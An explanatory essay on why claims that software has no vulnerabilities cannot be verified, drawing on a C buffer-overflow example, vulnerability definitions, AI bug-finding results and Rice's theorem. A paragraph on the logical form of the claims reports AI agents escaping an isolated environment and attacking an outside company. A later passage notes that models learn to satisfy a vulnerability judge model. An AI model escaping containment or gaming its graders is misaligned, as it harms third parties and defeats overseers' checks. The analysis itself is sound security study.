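# The unverifiability of claims that code contains no vulnerabilities

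## Proving a flaw exists and proving none remain

A vulnerability is a flaw in a computer program that lets an attacker make the program do something it must never do, such as reveal another person's data or run a stranger's commands. Although security specialists disagree about exactly what counts as a vulnerability, software makers like to claim that their programs contain none. That claim is very hard to support. Someone can show that a program has a flaw by making it fail while others watch, but no comparable demonstration can show that it has none. This difference now also matters for training AI systems on security work, because that training depends on automatic scoring, and a machine can score a claim that a flaw exists far more easily than a claim that none does.

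### A message that overflows its buffer

The C function below handles a message from the network. The first byte of the message gives the length of the text that follows, and the function copies that text into a 64-byte buffer, a reserved stretch of memory.

```c
void handle_message(const unsigned char *msg)
{
    unsigned char buf[64];
    unsigned char len = msg[0];    /* first byte: length of the text */
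    memcpy(buf, msg + 1, len);     /* copy that many bytes into buf  */
    process(buf, len);
}
```

The first byte can hold any number from 0 to 255, but the code never checks that number against the buffer's size of 64 bytes. If a sender puts 200 in the first byte and adds 200 letters, the copying routine `memcpy` writes 136 bytes past the end of the buffer, overwriting whatever the program stores there. On a machine without further protections, that can include the address where the program continues after the function ends, so a sender who chooses those bytes carefully can control what the computer does next.

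The missing comparison is a bug, the general word for a mistake in a program. An exploit is an input or program that uses a bug to an attacker's advantage. Many bugs have no exploit, for instance because only the machine's owner can reach the faulty code.

One extra line before the copy repairs the overflow:

```c
    if (len > sizeof buf) return;  /* refuse anything over 64 bytes */
```

The 200-letter message now does no harm, but this does not show that the repaired function is free of flaws, and it does have another one. If a sender puts 60 in the first byte and then sends nothing more, the number passes the check, and `memcpy` copies the 60 bytes that happen to lie in memory after the message, which may include part of someone else's password. If `process` echoes the text back, the sender receives those bytes. Heartbleed, a flaw that researchers found in 2014 in the encryption library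 OpenSSL, had this form.

Suppose the programmer fixes that as well, by telling the function how many bytes arrived and rejecting any message shorter than its first byte implies. Nobody can test every message, since there are 256²⁵⁶ different messages of 256 bytes, a number with 617 digits. But a short argument rules out the original overflow for all of them. The copy fills positions 0 through `len` − 1. After the check, `len` is at most 64, so the last position filled is at most 63, which is the last position in the buffer. This reasoning applies to every message because it doesn't depend on any particular one. However, it rules out only one kind of error. It doesn't establish what `process` does with the text, whether this sender should be able to send messages, or whether the compiler, the program that translates C into machine instructions, has translated the check correctly.

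### The logical form of the two claims

"There is a vulnerability" is an existential claim, and "there is none" is a universal one. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, give both a precise form. Fix a rule that the program $P$ must never break, and let $\mathrm{Viol}(P,x,s)$ mean that $P$, after running on the input $x$ for $s$ steps, has broken it. Because $s$ is a definite number, anyone can find out whether this holds by running the program and waiting. With $\exists$ for "there is", $\forall$ for "for every" and $\neg$ for "not", the two claims are:

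$$P \text{ is unsafe:}\quad \exists x\,\exists s\;\mathrm{Viol}(P,x,s)$$

$$P \text{ is safe:}\quad \forall x\,\forall s\;\neg\mathrm{Viol}(P,x,s)$$

Logicians label these forms $\Sigma_1$ and $\Pi_1$, hence the paper's title. Let the rule be "never write outside the buffer" and let $x$ be the 200-letter message: a single run of the original function settles the existential claim. An input that demonstrates a flaw in this way is a witness. (For some flaws, mainly leaks of secrets, the witness is a pair of inputs whose runs an observer compares.)

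No single example can prove that code has no vulnerabilities. A passed test shows that one input does no harm within a certain number of steps, and a million passed tests show this for a million inputs. As Kang and Kim observe, a series of failed attacks looks the same whether no exploit exists or the right one has not been tried yet. Their example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI had AI agents work on hacking exercises inside an isolated environment that the company had tested and validated. The agents chained together several previously unknown vulnerabilities, got out through the one component with limited internet access, and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The earlier test results were still correct, but no test had covered the path the agents took.

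Universal claims can be proved, as the argument about the buffer shows, although no single procedure can settle them for every program. Observation cannot establish them. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, reaches that conclusion through the philosophy of science. He argues that security concerns the future, and that a record without incidents is always compatible with an attack that has not happened yet. He had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That record neither shows that the password is safe nor refutes the claim that it is unsafe. Security advice therefore tends to pile up, because a new attack can justify adding a precaution but no observation can justify removing one. Herley does not dismiss formal proof, but he points out that every proof of security starts from assumptions about what an attacker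 can and cannot do, which security engineers call a threat model.

Kang and Kim's formula also fixes one rule in advance. In ordinary use, "no vulnerabilities" ranges over every kind of attack $k$ and every environment $e$ in which the program might run, including the hardware, the neighbouring programs and the state of memory at the start:

$$\forall k\,\forall e\,\forall x\,\forall s\;\neg\mathrm{Viol}_k(P,e,x,s)$$

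A computer can list inputs and step counts one after another, but nobody has a complete list of the kinds of attack. In *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, Böhme (2024) gives the example of Markup, a picture-editing tool that Google introduced with Android 9 in 2018. Five years later, researchers noticed that Markup only marked the cropped part of an image as cropped and left the data in the file, so people who had cropped out a card number might have shared it anyway. Markup could have passed every check for memory errors, because it lacked a property that nobody had thought to require. On Böhme's account, a proof is universal only for the properties someone has written down, within the chosen model of the system and under that model's assumptions.

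### An argument about training

Programmers look for witnesses largely by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to provoke failures. A fuzzer that sent random messages to the original function would trigger the overflow almost at once, since 191 of the 256 possible first bytes exceed 64. The fuzzer might not detect the overflow, though, because a program often keeps running for a while after it has damaged its own memory. A sanitizer solves this problem with extra code that stops the program as soon as it makes a specific kind of error, such as writing outside a buffer, and reports what happened and where.

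A proof checker helps establish universal claims, such as the claim that no flaws remain. It is a small program that reads a formal proof and accepts it only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Checking is mechanical even when the proof was very hard to find, and the result doesn't depend on whether a mathematician, a student or an AI system wrote it.

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by trial and error. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common. When a program computes the reward, for example by running tests on the model's code, no person has to grade the attempts.

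These pieces support an argument in four steps:

1. Anyone can check a claimed flaw cheaply, by running the program on its witness.
2. Nobody can check a claimed absence of flaws cheaply.
3. Training AI systems at scale needs cheap automatic checks.
4. So attacking skill gets a clean reward, and the defender's full goal, a program without vulnerabilities, does not.

Premise 1 is strongest for memory errors like the overflow. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that their team at the AI company Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs found by an earlier model, and all of them were real. They credit sanitizers, which separate real memory errors from imagined ones. The premise is weaker when the question is whether an attacker can use a flaw. *Antiproof* (2026) distinguishes a proof of vulnerability,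 which shows in isolation that code breaks a rule, from a proof of exploitability, which shows an attacker gaining something from a deployed system. A test program that calls `handle_message` directly with the 200-letter message proves a vulnerability, but it doesn't show that an outsider can get such a message to the function, since earlier code might discard everything over 50 bytes. Many other kinds of flaw also have no reliable sanitizer. The security firm SRLabs writes in *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* that nearly all AI output in its audits still needs an expert to judge reachability, context and impact. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws now hold up progress, as finding them once did. It is easy to check that an input triggers an error, but judging whether the error matters can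 take an expert an afternoon.

The way Carlini and colleagues run their model illustrates premise 2. Each run ends with either a bug report, which includes a working demonstration and steps to reproduce the bug, or a statement that no bug exists. A reader can check the report by running the demonstration, but the statement comes with nothing to run. A better model would make the statement more credible but still not checkable. However, premise 2 is too strong as worded, because the argument about the buffer established an absence, and a machine could check that argument instantly. The premise is true of the claim with all four quantifiers, but it can be challenged wherever someone narrows that claim to a stated rule.

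Premise 3 follows from the number of attempts that training has to score. *MiMo-V2.6* (Xiaomi LLM-Core team, 2026) describes a training run in which each step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, so about 25,000 attempts had to be scored before the next step could begin. In the security tasks, the model had to build an input that triggers a particular known bug, and the reward depended on whether the resulting sanitizer report matched the original in error type and location. The team ruled out a language model as the judge for these tasks because its verdict on the same input changed from run to run, though the same training run used language models to grade other work, such as documents and visual designs. Training at scale therefore needs a score that is automatic and takes little compute, and developers will accept one that is sometimes wrong.

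Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, surveyed more than fifty papers and found that developers who train models to write code can usually score the result by running it, while those who train models to detect or repair vulnerabilities mostly rely on labelled examples and similarity to a reference answer. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), reinforcement learning changes the form of the labelling problem but does not remove it. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) calls a reliable and efficient reward a key challenge and trains a separate model to judge whether generated code is vulnerable. A "not vulnerable" result from that model is only a judgment, and the model being trained learns to write code that receives it.

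This conclusion is about rewards and doesn't predict whether attackers or defenders will win. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic never explicitly trained Claude Mythos Preview to write exploits, and that the general coding improvements that gave it this ability also made it better at patching. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) set attacking and defending agents against each other and counted a defence as successful only if it kept the service available. On that measure, the gap between them was not statistically significant, which is weak evidence for parity but does count against an inevitable advantage for attackers. Defenders also want to find flaws, so they can use the attacker's reward, and a training environment can reward a patch that stops the witness from working. The one-line repair of `handle_message` would earn that full reward even though it leaves the leak in place.

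Most partial guarantees against vulnerabilities challenge premise 2. Memory-safe languages and type systems rule out whole bug classes, or families of flaws that share a mechanism, and the check takes little more work than compiling or running the program. In the safe part of Rust, for example, a program stops before it writes outside a buffer. Machine-checked proofs extend the challenge to any rule that someone can state as a formal specification. They give the universal claim a different kind of witness, because "this program has a proof of safety" is an existential claim, as Kang and Kim note, and the proof settles it. Checking a proof is automatic and takes little computation, so these proofs also challenge the conclusion. Information-flow proofs do the same for secrecy, where premise 1 needs amending too, because a single run may reveal nothing wrong. Security certificates don't challenge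 premise 2 as it applies to machines. They rely instead on the judgement of human evaluators, who are too slow and too expensive to score 25,000 attempts at a time. Incomplete automatic checks, such as scanners and judge models, also leave premise 2 unchallenged. They use the leeway in premise 3 by accepting a reward that sometimes passes flawed code.

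## What counts as a vulnerability

Kang and Kim assume that the rule a program must obey is already given. For a buffer the rule is obvious, but most programs come without a list of forbidden behaviour, so anyone who claims that a program has no vulnerabilities has to supply one.

The CVE programme (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) runs the public catalogue that gives each known flaw an identifier, such as CVE-2026-5199. Its rules define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability (roughly, to read data, alter data or stop a service). The rules also define it as anything that allows the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". NIST, the US standards institute, defines the term more broadly in its guide to risk assessment, as a weakness that a threat source could exploit,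 which may lie in an organisation's procedures as well as in its software. A company that never cancels the passwords of departing staff has a vulnerability by NIST's definition, but the CVE programme would not list it, because no product is at fault. NIST also counts accidents and natural disasters as threat sources, so its definition doesn't require an attacker.

Researchers usually do require one, and they state what the attacker can do. Böhme (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of ways to reason about software security, describes the ideal method as one that guarantees a system can withstand every attack within its threat model. Joining that idea to the CVE programme's second wording gives a definition precise enough to argue with: a vulnerability is a violation of a security policy that an attacker within a stated threat model can cause. The policy lays down who may do what with which data and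 services. Write $\pi$ for the policy, and let the threat model $T$ be the set of environments and inputs $(e,x)$ that an attacker can face or bring about. Then:

$$P \text{ has a vulnerability relative to } \pi \text{ and } T:\quad \exists (e,x)\in T\;\exists s\;\mathrm{Viol}_\pi(P,e,x,s)$$

(For policies about secrecy, a comparison between runs has to replace $\mathrm{Viol}$.)

This definition separates four terms that people often use interchangeably. The missing length comparison in `handle_message` is a bug. The general kind of mistake, an out-of-bounds write, is a weakness. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a numbered public list of weaknesses. Number 22, for example, is path traversal, in which an attacker puts `../` into a file name to reach files outside the permitted folder. The bug is a vulnerability if an attacker in the threat model can get a long message to the function.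 If the function only reads messages that the same program has just written, the bug is not a vulnerability. A vulnerability is exploitable if an attacker can gain something from it on a deployed system with its other defences in place.

That last condition can make a large difference. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine and five attempts at each. In 181 of the 250 attempts, the model turned a known crash into an exploit that ran arbitrary code. However, Anthropic had removed the browser's sandbox, which confines such code, and other protective layers. The result shows that the flaws were serious, but the test did not measure how many of them an attacker could use against an ordinary copy of Firefox. European product law uses the term "known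 exploitable vulnerability" for flaws near this end of the scale.

### Hard cases

Suppose a malformed command crashes a server, but only an administrator can send it. Administrators are already allowed to shut the server down, so under the usual policy the crash is a bug and not a vulnerability. It becomes a vulnerability if a hosting company lets each customer administer part of a shared server, because one customer could then cut off the others.

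MinIO, a file-storage system that can run across a cluster of machines, had a real flaw close to this one. Docker's *CVE-2026-42600* (2026) describes how anyone with the cluster's root credential could use path traversal to read files outside the folders that MinIO was set up to use. The credential already gives its holder control over the stored data, but the flaw also exposed any other file on the machine that the MinIO process could read. Every machine in the cluster holds the credential, so an attacker who took over one machine could use it against the others. The attacker therefore crosses a security boundary, although only after already gaining considerable access.

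A second difficulty is that a default feature can be dangerous even when it works as its designers intended. Log4J, a widely used Java logging library, shipped with a feature, on by default, that could fetch and load Java objects from a server named in the logged text. The feature met its specification but violated the policy of practically everyone who ran it, because an attacker who could get text into the log, perhaps by typing it into a login form, could make the program load the attacker's code.

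Documentation can still change whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability. In spring 2026, Mythos scanned curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet, and reported five supposedly confirmed vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl's development, reports in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the maintainers accepted one, and that three of the others were shortcomings curl's documentation already described. If a library's manual warns programmers never to pass it a certain kind of value, and an application passes one anyway, the vulnerability belongs to the application, because the library has kept to its own policy even though it took part in violating the application's.

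One setting can also block an attack that another makes possible. Suppose `handle_message` has one setting that switches off the length check to save time and another that makes the program accept messages only from the same machine. The first setting alone lets any outsider overflow the buffer. Adding the second prevents this, although another user of that machine might still be able to do it. An auditor who considers only outsiders would be right to find no vulnerability in this configuration, but the finding would no longer apply if an administrator later changed the second setting, even if the code had not changed. The MinIO flaw also depended on configuration. Installations on a single machine contain the bug, but an attacker cannot reach it because they never activate the faulty interface.

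Unwritten policies are the hardest to pin down. Early web browsers let a malicious site open another site in an invisible frame and read whatever the visitor could see there, such as their webmail. Browser makers then introduced the same-origin policy, which keeps pages from different sites apart. Böhme uses this case to argue that some behaviour counts as a vulnerability only in hindsight. Another of his examples is Bitcoin. Researchers proved that its agreement protocol had two desirable properties, safety and liveness, but a secure protocol of this kind also needs a way to hold cheating participants to account and protection for when an attacker splits the network. Formally verified software has had similar gaps in its specifications.

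The CVE programme's word "implicit" covers such cases. An implicit policy is roughly the sum of the objections users would make if asked, and they would have objected to the invisible frame. This works well enough for classifying a flaw after someone discovers it, but it is a poor basis for claiming that no flaws exist, because whoever makes the claim has to guess what people will object to later.

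In January 2018 researchers published Spectre, an attack on a feature that processors had used for many years. To save time, a processor guesses which way a program will branch and runs ahead. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work leaves traces in its fast memory that another program can detect by timing memory accesses. Programs that had seemed safe turned out to leak secrets, although nobody had changed their code.

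Vulnerability depends on both the code and the threat model, so identical code can be vulnerable under one threat model and not under another. Let $T_1$ be a threat model in which the attacker sees only a program's output, and $T_2$ one in which the attacker can also time the processor's memory accesses. The code had always leaked under $T_2$, and it still does not leak under $T_1$. In 2018 security engineers learned that $T_1$ no longer reasonably described real attackers.

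### How far competent judges agree

Assessors also disagree about ordinary findings, and severity ratings make the disagreement easy to measure. A rating reflects how much an attacker needs to exploit the flaw and how much damage follows. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how the curl team assesses both with the person who reported the flaw before choosing low, medium, high or critical. Many projects compute the rating with CVSS, a standard scoring system that runs from 0 to 10.

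Echo, a company that sells software supply chain security, compared the ratings that Mythos gave to 27 flaws with those from maintainers and independent CVSS scoring. Help Net Security gives the two distributions:

| Severity | Claude Mythos Preview | Maintainers and independent scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

Only one of the model's eight Critical ratings matched the independent rating. Overall, the two ratings differed in 14 cases. The model's rating was too high in 13 and too low in one, a flaw in the data-processing tool jq.

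The largest gap in severity ratings concerned Temporal Server, which runs long sequences of tasks, called workflows, for several teams or customers on shared machines and separates them by namespace. Anthropic's report to the maintainers, *ANT-2026-DJBBBBPE · temporalio/temporal* (2026), traces the flaw to a request that identified its namespace in two places. The server checked one and acted on the other, so a sender could pass the check for their own namespace and delete workflows in someone else's. Mythos rated the flaw Critical, while Temporal's maintainers scored it 2.3, which is Low.

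The maintainers agreed that the server broke its own policy but disagreed with the model's account of what an attacker would need. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-5199 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the attacker must have write permission in their own namespace and must know or guess the identifiers of the victim's workflows. Help Net Security adds that the attacker's namespace must already hold a privileged internal credential. The model had found the flaw by reading the code, and according to Anthropic's report, nobody had yet reproduced it on a running server.

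The same flaw in MinIO's code received three different severity ratings. Mythos rated it Critical, an outside security firm rated it High, and MinIO settled on Medium because an attacker needs the root credential and can only read files.

Echo's sample is small and includes only flaws that already had CVE identifiers. A much larger comparison found less disagreement. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, and by 2 November outside security firms had rated 1,868 of them. The firms' ratings matched Claude's exactly in 88.0% of cases. They lowered 169 ratings and raised 56. Agreement was lowest for Critical ratings, of which the firms kept 170 out of 302.

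Anthropic explains that Claude rates a flaw before any maintainer has commented, and that projects have their own severity rules, so two maintainers can rate the same flaw as critical and low. That fits the two-parameter definition well, but it cannot explain every mismatch. If a model's rating treats an attack as needing no credentials when it does need them, the mismatch comes from a factual error rather than a difference in policy. Some of the 13 excessive ratings in Echo's sample may be errors of this kind.

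Better evidence that the word itself is in dispute comes from curl, whose maintainers mostly accepted the facts but rejected the label. On 5 November 2026, a free scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects sent them 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one rated Medium and the rest Low. When the maintainers had analysed 34 of the reports, Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as Low. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), published on 18 November, gives the team's verdicts on all 45. The team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all Low, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three more were not bugs, and one described the problem backwards, so the proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to remove. The number of confirmed vulnerabilities had fallen from six to five, which suggests that the maintainers changed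 their minds about at least one.

Of the 45 reports, 41 identified something wrong with the code, but only five identified what curl's maintainers would call a vulnerability. Stenberg considers the reports high quality but thinks they used the word "vulnerability" far too readily. Many described problems that no user had ever run into.

He also mentions that the project has begun to raise its bar for what counts as a vulnerability. It now treats reports that seem too far-fetched as bugs more often than it used to, so some of the 36 might have been Low vulnerabilities a year earlier. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that in October a flood of reports had already driven the team to move all Low and Medium ones to its public bug tracker, where outsiders can help assess them.

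Anthropic's headline accuracy figure is 94.2%, the share of 6,376 reviewed findings that outside firms confirmed as real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts duplicates and "won't fix" findings among the confirmed findings, and its examples of "won't fix" include a bug that falls outside the project's threat model. By the definition above, such a bug is not a vulnerability, so the 94.2% and curl's 11% can both be correct, especially since no outside firm reviewed the reports curl received. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck questions the higher figure on other grounds. He wants to know how it accounts for duplicates and for findings that Anthropic later withdrew.

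### Why the bare claim has no truth value

These cases support the conclusion that "this program has no vulnerabilities" is neither true nor false until someone specifies a security policy and a threat model.

The claim that code contains no vulnerabilities means that no attacker can make the program break its security policy. Someone who means only that the program contains none of the well-known kinds of mistake has still chosen a security policy, which is the list of those mistakes.

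Whether the claim that code contains no vulnerabilities is true depends on the security policy. Every program is free of vulnerabilities under a policy that forbids nothing, while a policy that forbids servers to answer anyone gives every working server a vulnerability. Real policies lie between these extremes, but they differ enough to change whether the claim is true. When the curl project raises its threshold for a Low-severity vulnerability, the number of vulnerabilities in curl falls without any change to the program.

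It varies with the threat model too. Spectre is the clearest case, and the two cancelling settings are the most ordinary one.

The remaining premise, that the program determines neither the security policy nor the threat model, is the one most open to challenge, because code contains many hints about what its authors wanted. Temporal's server did check one of the two namespace fields, and nobody writes such a check unless they want to keep namespaces apart. Mythos inferred that policy from the code, and the maintainers agreed with it. But the code could not supply the threat model, such as how Temporal's customers grant write permission or whether a stranger could guess a workflow's identifier. Hints in the code can therefore establish part of the policy, but rarely all of it, and they establish even less about the attacker.

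If the premises hold, saying only that code contains no vulnerabilities is like saying that a bridge is strong enough without specifying a load. To assess the claim, an engineer needs to know what will cross the bridge, not a better measuring instrument. Herley describes a different problem, in which the claim is definite but no observation can establish it.

In conversation, people can often tell from context which attacker a speaker has in mind and what that attacker wants. When a browser maker talks about vulnerabilities, everyone assumes that the attacker controls a website and wants to get at the visitor's computer. A claim that the browser has no vulnerabilities is then either true or false, provided that the speaker and the listener assume the same things. The curl review shows what happens when their assumptions differ.

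People need to agree on much less to say that code has a vulnerability than to say that it has none. If the original `handle_message` runs on a server that accepts messages from strangers, it has a vulnerability under any policy that anyone would seriously adopt, so no one has to choose a policy first. Without that choice, a claim that it has no vulnerabilities would have to hold under all of those policies.

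### Where almost everyone agrees

The difficulty nearly disappears for some policies, and memory safety is the best example. Hardly anyone wants a program to write outside its buffers, whatever the program is for. The rule also doesn't depend on the maintainers' preferences, because the C language doesn't define what such a write does. This is called undefined behaviour, and a compiler may handle code that contains it in any way.

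A claim of memory safety can be made without most of the threat model. If no input makes the program access memory outside its buffers, it doesn't matter who can send inputs. "This program never writes outside its buffers" is therefore true or false without specifying an attacker, though it still depends on assumptions about the compiler and the hardware.

People who agree about the rule can still disagree about how serious a particular violation is. Anthropic's dashboard gives a low severity to a flaw in OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards, that is almost the same as the one in `handle_message`. The program copies data into a 32-byte buffer without checking the length. The dashboard lists a similar overflow in the telephone software Asterisk as critical. The OpenSC code was reading a configuration profile and the Asterisk code was reading a message from the network, which probably explains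 much of the difference. These ratings don't affect a claim that a program has no memory errors, because that claim rules out errors of every severity under any threat model.

How much such a claim is worth depends on the software. Böhme cites data from Google's Project Zero team showing that memory errors make up 80% of the vulnerabilities that attackers have been caught using. The share is far smaller for curl. Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe language would have prevented 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl's maintainers had confirmed in 2026 by mid-November. A Rust version of curl would still have had the other 67, and someone would have to write down what curl must never do before those could be ruled out.

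## What Rice's theorem rules out and what it leaves possible

No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, even a claim as uncontroversial as "this program never writes outside its buffers." This doesn't imply that no program can be certified.

### The theorem

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop. If such an algorithm, $H$, existed, a programmer could write a program $G$ that takes the text of any program $y$ and uses $H$ to check whether $y$ stops when given its own text as input. $G$ would run forever if the answer is yes and stop if it is no. Given its own text, $G$ would stop exactly when $H$'s answer is that it doesn't, so $H$ would be wrong about $G$.

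Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended the result from stopping to almost everything that a program computes. Let $\varphi_p$ be the function that the program $p$ computes: $\varphi_p(x)$ is the output of $p$ on the input $x$, and has no value if $p$ never stops on $x$. Let $A$ be a property that some of these functions have and others lack. Then no program $D$ stops on every $p$ with the answer

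$$D(p)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \varphi_p \text{ has } A\\ 0 & \text{if } \varphi_p \text{ lacks } A\end{cases}$$

Rice's theorem implies, for example, that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it returns the square of its input. Logicians call such a question undecidable. Rice himself worked with the sets of numbers that programs generate, and remarked that special methods will exist for particular functions.

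The theorem concerns only the function a program computes from inputs to outputs. *Rice's Theorem*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, points out that anyone can decide whether a program stops within five steps by running it for five steps. That doesn't contradict the theorem, because a fast program and a slow one can compute the same function. Whether a program writes outside a buffer also depends on how it runs. Two programs can return the same output for every input even if only one of them writes a stray byte into memory that nothing reads. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't cover memory errors directly, and showing that they are undecidable takes a separate proof.

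### An overflow that waits for another program

Take any program `a` and any input `i`, and write this function around them:

```c
void t(void)
{
    char buf[64];
    interpret(a, i);    /* run program a on input i      */
    buf[64] = 0;        /* valid positions are 0 to 63   */
}
```

The routine `interpret` simulates `a` step by step in a separate area of memory, so the simulation can't make `t` write out of bounds. The only out-of-bounds write in `t` is on its last line, which `t` reaches only if `a` stops. So `t` writes outside its buffer if and only if `a` stops on `i`.

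Suppose a tool could decide, for every program, whether it can write out of bounds. Someone could then find out whether `a` stops on `i` by giving the tool the text of `t`, without running `t`. That would solve the halting problem, so the tool cannot exist. The same construction works for any forbidden action that a programmer can put on the last line of `t`, such as sending the password file to a stranger.

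Requiring every program to stop would not remove the problem. Suppose `t` takes a number $x$ as input, simulates `a` for at most $x$ steps, and overflows only if `a` has stopped by then. This version finishes on every input, and anyone can test it on any particular $x$, but deciding whether some $x$ makes it overflow is still the halting problem. Rice found that his theorem also remains true when every program must produce an output for every input.

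### Confirming an error and confirming its absence

It is easier to confirm that a program has a memory error than to confirm that it has none. A search for memory errors can proceed in stages, where stage $n$ runs the program on the first $n$ inputs for $n$ steps each and checks every memory access. If input number $m$ causes an error at step $s$, the search finds it no later than stage $\max(m,s)$. The presence of a memory error is therefore semi-decidable, which means that some procedure always reports an error eventually if there is one, but may run forever if there is none.

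Setting a time limit does not fix this. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, an essay on the limits of verification, explains why using Turing machines, the simple model of a computer that Turing used in his proof. Let $f(n)$ be the largest number of steps that any machine with $n$ internal states runs before stopping, among those that stop. If an algorithm could compute $f$, it could solve the halting problem by running each machine for $f(n)$ steps and declaring that any machine still running will never stop. So no algorithm can compute $f$, or any function that always exceeds it. The values of $f$ also grow very fast. Some machine with only six states runs for more than $7.4\times10^{36534}$ steps before stopping. If that machine replaced `a` in `t`, a tester would have to wait that many steps for the overflow.

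The absence of memory errors is not even semi-decidable. If a procedure could eventually confirm it for every error-free program, running that procedure alongside the search for errors would always give an answer, which would decide a question that no algorithm can decide. Rice's paper contains a similar asymmetry: a procedure can list all the programs that ever produce a value, but no procedure can list exactly those that never do.

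This limits proofs as well. Suppose a proof system is sound, meaning it proves no false claims, and a computer can check its proofs. The computer can then go through all possible texts in order of length and check whether each is a proof that a given program never writes out of bounds. If every harmless program had such a proof, this search would eventually confirm that each of them is harmless, which is impossible. Every such proof system therefore leaves some harmless programs without a proof. It must leave infinitely many, because if only finitely many were missing, adding those cases as axioms would complete the system.

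One such program works through the consequences of ZFC, the axioms of set theory on which most of mathematics rests, and writes out of bounds if it ever derives a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the program is harmless, but Kurt Gödel's work implies that ZFC then cannot prove its own consistency, and so cannot prove the program harmless. Such a program can be short. In 2016 Stefan O'Rear built a Turing machine on this principle with 1,919 states, which the essay compares to 100 or 200 lines of Python. The essay goes too far in concluding that mathematics can never determine what such a program does. Anyone who accepts the consistency of ZFC as a further axiom can prove the program harmless in a few lines, although the proof then depends on that axiom.

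Few people write programs that search for contradictions in set theory, so the essay uses a ten-line program to show that ordinary code is affected too. The program looks for two prime numbers that add up to a given even number and crashes if it finds none. With integers of unlimited size, it never crashes if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture had gone unproved for more than 270 years when the essay was written. The essay argues that readers recognise the difficulty only because the conjecture is famous, and that equally hard problems could lie unnoticed in everyday programs. That is possible, but a programmer who writes to a buffer usually has some reason to think that the index stays in range, and that reason is often the outline of a proof. The essay also explains that people who prove programs correct tend to write the program and the proof together, and keep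 the program simple enough for the proof to succeed.

### Four ways to certify programs anyway

Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, uses the halting problem and Rice's theorem to argue that "there are always more undiscovered vulnerabilities in any modern deployed software". He imagines a function that labels each state of each program as secure or vulnerable, and argues that computing it would also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. This rules out a general method for listing vulnerabilities, but it doesn't show that any particular program has one. For example, reading a program that prints a single word and stops is enough to see that it has no memory errors.

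Spring also treats "undecidable" as though it meant "uncountable", or too numerous to put even in an infinite list. But the set of programs that stop is both undecidable and countable. A computer can list them all by running every program in stages, although no algorithm can decide for every program whether it belongs on the list. Spring's practical advice is to patch quickly and build systems that can survive a breach. The record of flaws in large software is enough to support that advice without the theorem.

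The mistake in "so nobody can certify code" is easiest to see in symbols. With $D$ standing for a certifier and $p$ for a program, the reduction proves the first of these lines, and the second is true as well:

$$\neg\exists D\;\forall p\quad D \text{ answers correctly about } p$$

$$\forall p\;\exists D\quad D \text{ answers correctly about } p$$

The second line is trivially true because, for any given program, either a certifier that always answers "safe" or one that always answers "unsafe" is right. Knowing which one is right requires an argument about the program itself. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) also distinguishes deciding a property for one function from deciding it for all functions.

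*A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026), which has a computer-checked proof, lists three requirements that no certifier can meet together: accept every program, always finish, and be right whether or not the program has the property. The reduction also assumes unlimited memory, because `a` may need any amount of it. Dropping any one of these requirements, or the memory assumption, makes some form of certification possible.

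A certifier can handle a single program for which somebody supplies a proof, or a restricted class of programs, instead of every program. Cousot (2007) describes Astrée, an analyser that aims to prove the absence of run-time errors in C programs that use neither recursion nor dynamic memory allocation. Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025) write in *Software is Infrastructure* that even the halting problem is decidable for some languages expressive enough for writing device drivers.

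People can also help the tool by stating facts about the program, such as "this counter never exceeds 64", which the tool then only has to check. *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, shows that finding such facts is strictly harder than checking them when there are infinitely many possible facts to choose from. It also proves a version of Rice's theorem for both tasks, so even a checker cannot always give the right answer without further help.

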